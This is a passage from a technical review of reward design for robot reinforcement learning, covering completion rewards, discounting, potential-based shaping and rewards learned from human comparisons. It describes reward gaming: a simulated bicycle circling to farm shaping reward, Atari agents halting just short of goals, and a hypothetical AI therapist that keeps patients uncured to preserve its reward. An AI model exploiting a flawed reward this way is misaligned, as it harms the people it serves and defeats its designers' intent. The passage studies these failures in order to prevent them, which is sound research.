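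Someone still has to sort the states into tiers. For a real robot, a success classifier can identify the goal states, but it doesn't separate obstacles from background, and it would count a chipped cup standing on the shelf as a goal.

### Speed as a tie-breaker

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper about language models, studies the simplest reward, which is 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise. It proves that a policy that remains optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 first maximizes the probability of success, then minimizes length among equally successful policies.

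This is probably the most attractive version of the view, since a policy of this kind never trades reliability for time. The discount factor γ must be close to 1, and how close depends on the task. In the cup example, γ must be above 0.9975 for the policy to reject a shortcut that saves four steps at a 1 per cent risk of failure. The values of 0.97 to 0.99 that worked well for Orsini and colleagues are too low to meet this condition. Raising γ also weakens the preference for speed. *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma in robot training, where a low discount factor can make a late success count for too little, while a high one favors faster completion only mildly.

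### Robots that outpace their teachers

Luo and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that a reward for completion alone can produce fast and reliable robots. A learned success classifier supplied the reward for almost every task, and tasks that involved grasping added a small penalty for gripper actions. For most tasks, they compared the reinforcement learning policy with an imitation policy trained on the same number of episodes and human corrections. The reinforcement learning policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task below.

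| Task | Imitation: success (%) | Imitation: time (s) | Reinforcement learning: time (s) | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 29 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Solid-state drive assembly | 79 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| USB grasp and insertion | 26 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Cable clipping | 95 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Shelf, side panel 1 | 77 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, side panel 2 | 79 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
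| Shelf, top panel | 35 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Car dashboard assembly | 41 | 20.3 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| Handover between two arms | 79 | 16.1 | 13.6 | 1.2 |
| Timing belt assembly | 2 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1.03 |
| Average time | | 9.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 |

Luo and colleagues give two reasons for the speed. Imitation cannot improve on slow or clumsy demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning with a discount factor below 1 favors policies that reach the reward sooner. Discounting does make an earlier completion bonus worth more, but they report no comparison in which only the discount factor changes. A policy might also finish sooner because it fumbles less and needs fewer retries.

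In cable clipping, the imitation policy already succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning still cut the time by about 40 per cent, so a higher success rate can't fully explain the speedup. In pan flipping, success more than doubled but the time hardly changed, perhaps because gravity determines how long a flip takes. Discounting is a plausible cause of much of the speedup, but its share is unknown.

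In the same experiments, the completion reward specified the tasks well enough, but people had to show the robot how to reach it. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded on any of the three tasks in this test. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections during training, it succeeded every time at pan flipping, 48 per cent of the time at inserting the memory card and never at assembling the dashboard.

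### Counting the steps that remain

The robotics company Physical Intelligence made completion time an explicit part of the objective. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is 0 for the step that completes the task, −C for a failure, where C is a large constant, and −1 for every other step. The shelf-stocking humanoid of Sala Sisó and colleagues has a reward of the same form.

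Rewards are not discounted, so the return from any moment in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. A value function learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. Its highest value, 0, is at completion.

As with the humanoid, C has to exceed the number of steps left, or failing immediately would score better than continuing. The espresso task has a limit of 200 seconds and the robot runs at 50 steps per second, so if every control step counts, C must be above 10,000.

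The value function influences the policy through the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. During training on a specific task, Amin and colleagues look 50 steps ahead:

advantage = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + (value after them) − (value now)

Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot hesitates and the second prediction is 390, the advantage is −40. A movement that makes failure more likely also lowers the advantage, because the later prediction then gives more weight to the failure penalty C.

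The policy is trained with text labels instead of these numbers. Actions above a threshold are labelled "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". The model learns to imitate both kinds, each with its label, and is given the positive label when it runs the robot. Human corrections are always labelled positive. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own data was labelled positive, but only about 10 per cent for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow. They could also exaggerate the difference between the two labels when running the robot, but found that doing this too much can make its movements overly aggressive.

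The main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. After the model trained on its own attempts, throughput more than doubled for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and the failure rate roughly halved. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of training raised throughput by 50 per cent. The first round brought the success rate above 90 per cent, and the second mainly added speed. For box assembly, throughput fell after the first round but reached twice its original level after the second.

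Throughput depends on both speed and success rate, so these figures don't measure speed alone. The final success rate for espresso was above 90 per cent. As a rough calculation, if failures fell from about 20 to 10 per cent, the extra successes would raise throughput by only an eighth, so most of the gain must have come from shorter attempts. Shorter attempts don't always explain such gains. With *HELP* (2026), another method for improving robot policies over repeated rounds, throughput also more than doubled in most cases, but mainly because the robot succeeded more often. The time per task rose in the first round and fell only in the second.

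### Newer results on speed

Other recent robots have also become faster than the people who taught them. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, also from Physical Intelligence, used a discounted reward of 1 when a human supervisor judged an attempt successful. Their robots installed screws, fastened zip ties and plugged in chargers and network cables. They did the hardest part of the task up to three times faster, and their success rate at inserting a screw rose from 20 to 65 per cent. On some tasks the robot was faster than a person operating it by remote control. *RL-100* (2025) reports 20 successes per unit of time, against 17 for the expert who gave the demonstrations and 13 for beginners. It attributes this speed partly to the reward, and also to more efficient processing of camera data and faster computation of each action.

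A completion reward can also help where a slow reaction means failure. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained robots to balance a ball, kick one in table soccer, pass objects and pick up moving ones. With at most ten minutes of robot data per task, average success rose from 42 to 97 per cent. They measured success, not completion time, so the result supports completion as a training signal but doesn't show that the robots hurried.

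Several groups doubt that discounting alone is a good way to make a policy faster. *SpeedAug* (2025) notes that a policy trained on slow demonstrations rarely tries anything fast, so it needs many attempts to discover that moving faster earns a higher return. *SpeedTuning* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards speed directly. It keeps an imitation policy fixed and trains a second policy to choose how fast to play back the first one's movements. The reward is 1 for completion plus αvᵝ at each decision, where v is the chosen speed multiplier and α and β set the strength of the incentive.

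Their robots became more than 2.4 times faster on all six tasks. The way the robot sped up when pouring almonds best supports the completion view. It hurried through opening the lid and picking up the can, slowed down to pour, and then sped up again, taking 200 steps instead of 500. Since it would lose the completion reward if it spilled, training favored rushing only the parts of the job that could be rushed safely.

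The speed reward worked best at a strength of β = 2, and a large β gave lower success rates. With β = 0, training was unstable, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to relying on the discount factor alone. The instability may also have come from the speed term, which at β = 0 is the same positive number at every decision, whatever the speed. When an episode ends at completion, a constant like that favors delay, so this may not be a fair test of discounting.

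*Z-1* (2026) rewards speed more cautiously. Its score for a success shrinks with the time taken, but when every attempt in a batch succeeds, the slowest gets zero and the others get positive values. The paper warns that marking slower successes as negative examples can overemphasize short attempts at the expense of reliable ones.

### What the word "success" has to cover

This view assumes the success signal covers everything that matters. If the signal leaves out a precaution that takes time, the reward favors skipping that precaution, and the faster result will look like an improvement.

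The gain from speed can easily be overstated. In *Reinforcement Learning to Improve Delta Robot Throws for Sorting Scrap Metal*, Louette, Lambrechts and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm above a conveyor belt to throw pieces of scrap into bins instead of placing them. The reward for a successful throw is the time that placing would have taken minus the time used, and the reward for a miss is only minus the time used. In a real test, throwing took 332 milliseconds on average, 48 fewer than placing, which Louette and colleagues report as a 13 per cent advantage. But only 62 of 75 throws landed in the bin, while placing never missed.

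Throwing successfully delivered about 2.5 pieces per second of arm movement, and placing about 2.6. With the measured times, placing would also score higher under the team's own reward, by about 18 milliseconds a piece. Throwing had scored higher in simulation, where throws took 107 milliseconds, compared with 180 for placing, and landed 89 per cent of the time. The reward also has no penalty for where a missed piece ends up, so throwing is worse than these scores suggest if missed pieces contaminate other bins.

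People who favor completion rewards can answer that this calls for a better definition of success, not for instructions about how to move. Amin and colleagues had raters judge several aspects of quality before labeling an attempt, and an espresso didn't count if the robot spilled coffee or dropped the filter holder. In a separate test, they laid out a shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it wrongly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time and still worked fast.

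That is good evidence that a stricter success signal can remove a visible fault without giving up speed. It is weaker evidence about faults that leave no visible trace. The computer that Luo and colleagues' robots assembled did start up afterward, which is a much stronger check than a photograph of the finished board. But the completion reward wasn't the only protection for the parts, because in tasks involving contact, a separate low-level controller limited the arm's commanded motion for safety, regardless of the policy's output.

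## The view that reward should follow changes in progress

Rewarding progress guides a learner before its first success, but it can also reward the learner for never reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught a simulated bicycle to keep its balance and then to ride to a goal. When they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal, it learned to ride in circles, earning a reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and moving away without penalty on the other half. If each meter closer earned one point, a circle 10 meters across would earn 10 points a lap for as long as the bicycle stayed upright.

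The simplest fix is to subtract points for lost progress at the same rate as gains earn them, so that each lap earns 10 points and loses 10. People who take this view will use a progress score, including a learned one, but they reward only changes in it, adding points when it rises and subtracting them when it falls.

### Why shaping leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward. They start from any function Φ that gives each state a score, which they call a potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, potential-based shaping adds

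F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward the agent would have received anyway, the base reward. Their theorem is that this addition never changes which policy is best, however good or bad the scores are.

The proof takes a few lines. Add up the discounted shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After T steps, only two terms remain:

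γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In an episode that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded scores, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A developer who makes such a change has to know enough about the environment to rule that out.

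Shaping that doesn't change the best policy can help only by speeding up learning, but the speedup can be large. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, drew about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid. About 5,000 of them led to the intended policy, but how quickly a standard learning algorithm adopted it varied widely among those 5,000. On a chain of 60 states, intermediate rewards sped up learning when they rose toward the goal, but when they were all the same size, learning was slower than with no intermediate rewards.

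In theory, the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. The shaped reward is then zero for the best action and negative for every other action, so the agent can recognize a good action without waiting for the outcome. Progress scores suit this role because they resemble a value function.

Even the ideal potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave it to an agent on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the agent's initial guess of each action's value. The agent learned quickly and reliably with a guess of 0.01, but with a guess of 1 or −1 it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

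### What the last state has to be worth

Most robot episodes end, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return, and it depends on what the policy did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits from the same state. The first has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first exit is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent picks the exit with no base reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

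A progress model creates a milder version of this in the cup task. Suppose the base reward is 1 for a cup on the shelf and the model also gives the finished state a score of 1. The leftover term then adds γᵀ to a completion bonus that is already worth γᵀ. At γ = 0.95, the four steps that the fast route saves are worth 0.136 in base reward, and the leftover term doubles this to 0.273. A penalty of 0.2 for rough handling on the fast route would deter the robot under the base reward alone, but not once the leftover term is added.

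The leftover term also rewards near misses. If the episode ends with the robot dropping the cup next to the shelf, and the model still scores the scene 0.9, the policy receives nine tenths of the leftover bonus despite failing. The highest risk of dropping the cup at which the fast route still has the higher expected return then rises from 18.5 to about 34 per cent.

Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. The last step then subtracts the robot's accumulated score. A robot that finishes from a score of 0.9 receives 0.1, which is the base reward of 1 minus 0.9, and one that drops the cup from there receives −0.9. Grześ had earlier proposed omitting the shaping reward on the last step, but this isn't enough, because the robot then keeps the score of the state just before the end.

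The same rule applies when time runs out. A robot with a progress score of 0.9 at the time limit loses that 0.9, although the same state keeps its usual score in episodes that continue past it. The one exception is when training software adds the estimated value of continuing to an episode it cuts short. With shaping, that estimate already includes −Φ(s_T), so setting the potential to zero as well would subtract the score twice.

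A zero potential at the end also makes a constant bonus harmless. Adding c to the reward at every step can make a robot linger or quit, because the bonus stops when the episode does. Müller and Kudenko point out that, except at the end, this bonus is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). If the terminal potential is zero, the last step pays c/(1 − γ), the discounted value of receiving c at every step forever. The robot then gains no extra bonus by changing the length of the episode.

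Shaping eventually subtracts all the reward it adds, so it can't give the policy a reason to finish. Müller and Kudenko stress that the preference for ending at the goal has to come from the base reward. The size of the potential also matters during learning. If a developer doubles the progress score but leaves the completion bonus at 1, finishing from a score of 1.8 gives a reward of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Finishing is still the best policy, but a learner whose estimates start at zero will at first learn to avoid it.

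Slow progress can also receive a negative shaping reward, as a mistake would. This happens when a step raises the score from Φ to Φ + δ and δ is less than Φ(1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.98 and a score of 0.9, the cutoff is 0.018. A perfect run that progresses evenly over more than about 55 steps therefore receives negative shaping rewards near the end. Standing still receives a slightly lower reward, but the difference may be hard for a learner to detect when the scores are noisy.

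### Does a plain difference make robots stall?

Many developers would leave out the γ inside the bracket and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the reward. According to *Robo-Dopamine*, this reward makes robots stagnate. The paper's progress model compares camera images from before and after a movement with images of the start and the finished task. It predicts what share of the remaining distance the robot has covered if the movement was an improvement, or what share of its earlier progress it has lost if the movement was a setback. This keeps the running score between 0 and 1.

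Their argument starts from the discounted return. Each score enters it twice, as a gain when the robot arrives in a state and as a loss when it leaves. The gain has weight γᵗ⁻¹ and the loss γᵗ, so a share of (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹ remains:

return = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

Apart from constants, this is the return from giving the score itself as the reward at every step in an episode that never ends. The developers conclude that the robot will stay in a high-scoring unfinished state, an incentive they call the semantic trap.

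The algebra is right, but it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. The finished state has the highest score, so it is the best place to stay. If the episode stops at completion, the sum gains a last term of γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T), which is exactly what staying in the finished state forever would have added. A robot with an accurate score and a safe last step therefore does better by finishing.

Rewarding changes in progress can make a robot stall when the last step is risky. Suppose the robot is waiting at a score of 0.9 and could try to place the cup. With probability p it succeeds and gains 0.1. Otherwise the cup breaks and the score drops to 0 for good, a loss of 0.9. The attempt is worth 0.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = p − 0.9 on average, and waiting is worth 0, so the robot should wait unless its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If it faces the same choice at any other score Φ, its chance of success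 must be above Φ, so the required chance rises as the robot gets closer to finishing.

The table compares this with other designs. It assumes that the robot could wait forever and, in the rows with shaping, that the terminal potential is zero.

| Reward | Waiting at 0.9 | Trying the last step | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 0 | p − 0.9 | 90% |
| Plain difference and a completion bonus of 1 | 0 | 2p − 0.9 | 45% |
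| Shaping and a completion bonus of 1 | −0.9 | p − 0.9 | Any |
| Shaping alone | −0.9 | −0.9 | No preference |

Shaping with a bonus gives an attempt the same value as the plain difference does, but it penalizes waiting. At γ = 0.95, the penalty for each step at 0.9 is 0.045, and with discounting these penalties eventually add up to 0.9. Since the robot will lose its 0.9 even if it waits, any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

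The incentive to stall is weaker when a failure isn't final. If the cup lands unharmed and the robot can climb back to 0.9 in nine steps and try again, the plain difference favors attempting the last step once the success rate reaches only 66 per cent at γ = 0.95, or 30 per cent at γ = 0.99. The stalling argument is therefore strongest for tasks where the last step is difficult and a failure is hard to recover from. Some tasks in *Robo-Dopamine* have at least a difficult last step, such as fitting a block with four holes onto four pegs with millimeter precision.

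The full reward in *Robo-Dopamine* is

r = r_gold + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r_gold is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. To test the formula, the developers removed the shaping method on three of their real-robot tasks. Average success fell from 85.0 to 41.3 per cent, and they report that the robot reached "good-enough" states and stagnated. Changes to the score itself did less damage. Using one way of estimating progress instead of averaging three cost between 15.0 and 22.5 points, and skipping the adaptation to each new task cost 21.8.

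This is the most direct evidence that how a score is converted into reward can matter more than how accurate the score is. The evidence would be stronger if the paper specified the reward in the weaker version. The drop isolates the effect of the shaping formula only if that version kept the completion bonus. If the bonus was removed too, the drop combines the effects of two changes, and the table suggests that the bonus alone would halve the success rate a robot needs before it attempts a task. The paper also reports only an average over the three tasks, so one very risky task could account for much of the drop.

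In theory, adding shaping to a completion reward changes only the speed of learning, and the results fit this better in simulation than on real robots. Across ten simulated tasks, final success was nearly the same with shaping (81.0 per cent) as with the completion reward alone (79.9 per cent), but shaping needed about 30 per cent fewer attempts to get most of the way to that level. On eight real tasks, final success was 95.2 per cent with shaping and 68.0 per cent without. When time on a real robot is limited, slower learning can also lower final success.

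### A score that falls when the cup does

The theorem holds for any potential, even a random one, but a bad potential can still waste a robot's training time. Nie and colleagues describe how this happens with scores based on elapsed time. A model trained on labels that only rise may keep raising its score after the robot drops a cup, so the movement that caused the drop earns a positive shaping reward. Later shaping rewards offset this gain, but until then the learning algorithm may credit the wrong action.

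Their solution uses about 100,000 recordings of real robots, including failures. Annotators mark where progress stalled, reversed or recovered, but not how far along the task was. If a cup slips and the robot picks it up again, the model has to score the slip lower than the moments before it and after the recovery. Labels based on time still set the overall scale.

Nie and colleagues compared several progress models using the same shaping formula, which set the potential to zero whenever an episode ended, including at the time limit. The base reward was the simulator's success test. The table gives success rates on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. Each column covers ten tasks, and the amount of practice is the same for every row within a column.

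| Reward | Spatial (%) | Object (%) | Goal (%) | LIBERO-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 |
| With the *Robo-Dopamine* score | 36.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 31.7 |
| With the *Robometer* score | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| With the score of Nie and colleagues | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 |

Their own score added 18 points on average, while the other two added between 3 and 4. On the Goal tasks, the robot did 10 points worse with *Robometer* shaping than with no shaping. All four rewards have the same best policy in theory, so the differences reflect how quickly the robot learned within its allotted practice. The comparison with *Robo-Dopamine* isn't quite fair, because that model adapted to each task from a single demonstration, as its developers recommend, while the other two each had 200 recordings per group of ten tasks.

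A more controlled test on four of the LIBERO-10 tasks isolates the effect of the marked events. A reward model trained further on time labels alone led to 46.1 per cent success. Adding the events raised this to 74.7 per cent, while adding judgments about which of two whole attempts was better, in place of the events, raised it only to 46.9 per cent. Training on the events alone gave the lowest success, 17.9 per cent. That model often ranked states correctly, but its scores typically varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, so the shaping reward was almost zero.

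On recordings in which the robot lost progress and never regained it, even the best model in that test scored the later state lower in only 54 per cent of the checks, compared with 42 per cent for time labels alone. A robot trained with this score as its only reward could have learned to exploit such errors. Used alongside a separate test of success, the score sped up learning considerably.

Success was also higher with shaping on real robots. After 30 minutes of training, average success on three insertion tasks was 60.0 per cent with shaping and 23.3 per cent when the only reward was a person's judgment of success. On three other tasks (stacking bowls, pressing buttons and putting vegetables on a plate), it was 90.0 per cent with shaping and 66.7 per cent without it. Each figure combines three training runs per task, with 20 test attempts per run.

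### Shaping without a base reward

In *ProgAgent*, Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026) use the shaping formula as the entire reward. They train a progress model on videos of experts and give a simulated robot a reward of γΦ(now) − Φ(before) at each step. They cite Ng and colleagues' theorem as a guarantee that this preserves the best policy.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee when there is no base reward, because every policy is then equally good and shaping preserves that tie. If the terminal potential is zero, every policy's return is −Φ(s₀), as in the last row of the earlier table. A perfectly learned value function would predict −Φ(s) in each state, and no action would have a higher estimated value than any other.

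Such a robot can learn only from imperfect value estimates or from the way its episodes end. Tan and colleagues set no special potential for the last state. If that state's potential is its learned score, the return is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). This is a sensible objective in episodes of fixed length, because the robot should be as close to completion as possible when time runs out and gains nothing by getting there early. If episodes end at completion, discounting again favors finishing quickly. In both cases the learned score defines the task, so any error in the score is also an error in the objective.

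The method worked in simulation. After learning three tasks in sequence, the robot succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time at pressing a button, 73.5 per cent at opening a door and 72.6 per cent at closing a window. The next best method on each task scored less than one percentage point lower. None of the comparisons changes the shaping formula, so the results show that a progress score can train a robot, but not that the theorem explains the success.

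Because so much depends on the score, Tan and colleagues also make its predictions more conservative by training them toward zero, with high uncertainty, on images from the robot's own attempts. Removing this step lowered success on the window task, a drop they attribute to high scores for unfamiliar states. As the robot improves, however, more of its attempts succeed, and the same step pushes their scores down too.

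### What shaping carries over from the base reward

Shaping will not stop a robot from hurrying. In the cup task, the starting score is 0, so with a terminal potential of zero, shaping adds nothing to the total for either route. The robot should still accept an 18.5 per cent risk of dropping the cup to save four steps.

The discount factor sets that limit, and developers who use the same shaping formula choose very different values for it. *Robo-Dopamine* uses γ = 0.98 on real robots, which makes saving four steps worth a failure risk of up to 7.8 per cent. Nie and colleagues use 0.999, which lowers the limit to 0.4 per cent. *Robo-Dopamine* also suggests defining γ as e^(−λh), where h is the length of a step and λ is a fixed rate. A second of delay then discounts the reward by the same factor however many steps it contains, which keeps such limits from shifting when the control rate changes.

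Shaping also preserves errors in the base reward. Nie and colleagues take their completion reward from the simulator or a human operator, so a mistake in the progress score cancels out of the total. In *Robo-Dopamine*, by contrast, the completion reward, r_gold, is 1 when the learned score reaches 0.95, which lets the robot practice without a person watching. If a scene wrongly scores 0.95, the robot earns the full completion bonus, and shaping preserves the incentive to reach that scene.

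The proof in *Robo-Dopamine* also assumes that the episode never ends, and the paper doesn't set the potential to zero when an episode does end. If the finished state keeps a score of 0.95 or more, the reward for completion is nearly twice what was intended. A state that scores 0.9 when time runs out also keeps part of that extra reward. Setting the terminal potential to zero would fix both problems, but it wouldn't correct a false completion. Language models trained on differences between the scores of successive reasoning steps depend on their final reward in the same way.

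The cancellation also means that a better progress score doesn't reward a robot for being more careful. Suppose the model detects when the robot scrapes the cup against the wall, and lowers its score by 0.3 from then on. The scrape immediately reduces the robot's reward by about 0.3. But the lower score raises the shaping reward of every later step by 0.015 at γ = 0.95, and when the final score is subtracted at the end, it is 0.3 smaller. After discounting, these gains add up to exactly the original loss, so a policy that scrapes the cup has the same return as one that doesn't. A penalty for the scrape lasts only if it is part of the base reward.

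## The view that the peak comes from misreading human judgments

Shaping takes the base reward as given, but a reward fitted to people's choices can itself be wrong. Some researchers trace this error to the formula used to infer rewards from choices. Christiano and colleagues use a formula that assumes each choice depends only on the rewards inside the two clips being compared. If a rater prefers a clip because of what they hope will happen next, that hope can be counted as reward already earned in the clip.

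The formula can also err in the opposite direction. In 2022, Knox and colleagues gave the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding toward the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within either clip, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the clip where the car is about to crash.

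Christiano and colleagues tried to keep raters' expectations out of their judgments by telling them to judge only what they saw, and to treat a clip that starts just after the player's death as average play. But the raters also had to play each Atari game for five minutes first, which presumably taught them what tends to happen next.

### What the choices leave open

Even if raters followed these instructions perfectly, their choices wouldn't fully determine the reward. Suppose both clips last k steps and we add a constant c to the reward at every step. Both sums rise by ck, so their difference stays the same and the formula predicts the same choices. But in an episode of T steps, the constant adds cT to the undiscounted return, and T may depend on the policy.

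In the cup task, suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the cup is on the shelf. The careful route then returns −10, the fast route −6 and waiting until the time limit −20. Adding c = 1.5 to each step's reward makes it 0.5, and the returns become 5, 3 and 10. Both rewards fit the raters' choices equally well, but the robot hurries under the first and waits until the time limit under the second. Which reward the developer ends up with may depend on details such as the network's starting weights.

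Knox and colleagues found that in grid worlds where episodes could end early, rewards fitted with the standard formula led to catastrophically poor policies unless they added a fix for the constant. This happened with both human and simulated choices.

Christiano and colleagues knew that comparisons don't determine the reward's additive constant, so they shifted the learned rewards to average zero. This doesn't guarantee the right constant, but it did no harm in their experiments because they hid episode endings from the agent, so the constant added the same amount to every policy's return.

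Hiding the endings can cause its own problems. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also hid them in nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. In one of these, Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its air runs out, and the agent never learned to do so. A small penalty replaced the end of the game, but someone has to choose the size of such a penalty, and this one was too small because the agent could more than make up for it by using the extra time to shoot enemies.

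People's choices can also fail to show how much they want the policy to hurry. When each clip is a single step, the discount factor γ doesn't affect how well a reward fits the data, so the developer can choose any γ, and that choice sets the speed incentive.

Raters' choices between clips also may not show how much risk is acceptable. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who always picks the clip with the better outcome makes the same choices in both cases. Real raters are less consistent when outcomes are similar, and how often they waver gives some information about the sizes of the rewards. The risk a robot accepts to save time may therefore depend on how consistently people answered.

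### When a means becomes an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a learned reward mixes what people want with what they expect to lead to it. Let r be the true reward and V\* the value of each state, meaning how much more reward than average the best policy can expect from there. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if

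c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

for some β above 0 and up to 1, which they call the degree of conflation. The numbers c (positive) and k only rescale and shift r̂. At β = 1, the learned reward is pure value. A progress score given as a reward at every step is close to that extreme, however the developer obtained it.

Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability ε at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or continue to the goal. The goal has a reward of M, and from there the agent returns to the common state.

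With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 over 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, the best possible average. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 instead of −1 in the intermediate state.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
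| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

Staying now looks almost five times as good as moving on, although it has the worst true average of any policy. Any learned reward above 0.99 in the intermediate state would have the same effect.

Very little conflation is needed. The intermediate state is one step from a reward of 100, so its value is about 97 points higher than that of the common state. Staying becomes better than moving on at a mixture of roughly 98 per cent reward and 2 per cent value.

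Their main theorem generalizes this example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, a policy that maximizes the learned reward will stay in the intermediate state if M is large enough and ε small enough.

Another theorem shows how the standard formula can conflate value with reward. Suppose raters judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and each comparison shows two single moves from the same starting state. The starting state adds the same amount to both clips, so only the values of the two final states affect the choice. The formula has no term for value, so it counts the difference as reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

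The last theorem combines the two and shows that, in the three-state example, a reward learned in this way leads to the worst policy whenever M exceeds a modest threshold, about 1.01 for ε = 0.01. With longer clips, the formula produces a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe failures there too, but the theorem about learning covers only single moves.

They identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can't often visit the states with high reward, and it can easily stay in a state with high value but little reward. The cup task fits this description if the episode ends at completion, but not if it continues and the finished state keeps its high score. So the danger depends on how episodes end as well as on how the developer interpreted the choices.

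Marklund and colleagues also give a hypothetical example outside robotics and games. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder partly by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI therapist trained on a reward learned from transcripts might keep asking for one-minute efforts, since a cured patient would stop coming. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be a neat mixture of reward and value.

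### The ladder and the window

Their real examples come from the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons per game. Normally, the team kept adding new comparisons during training. In a separate test, they froze the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than the original, and its predicted reward rose as its game score fell.

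Marklund and colleagues describe the agents' behavior in two of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which they attribute to a separate fault, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

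Both agents stopped just short of a result, as the theory predicts. But these cases are weak evidence that people's expectations caused the problem, because the frozen models were apparently trained on choices made by simulated raters. Those raters were programs that picked whichever clip had the higher game score, without predicting what came next. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the problem to imprecise timing. Each clip lasted 1.7 seconds and was judged only on its total score, so the model could easily assign some of the credit for a point to the moments before it.

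The same caution applies to a remark by Christiano and colleagues that learned rewards favor behavior usually followed by reward. The remark concerns simulated robots trained on 1,400 choices per task, and those choices also came from a program rather than people. Marklund and Van Roy nevertheless cite it as a sign that people consider the future.

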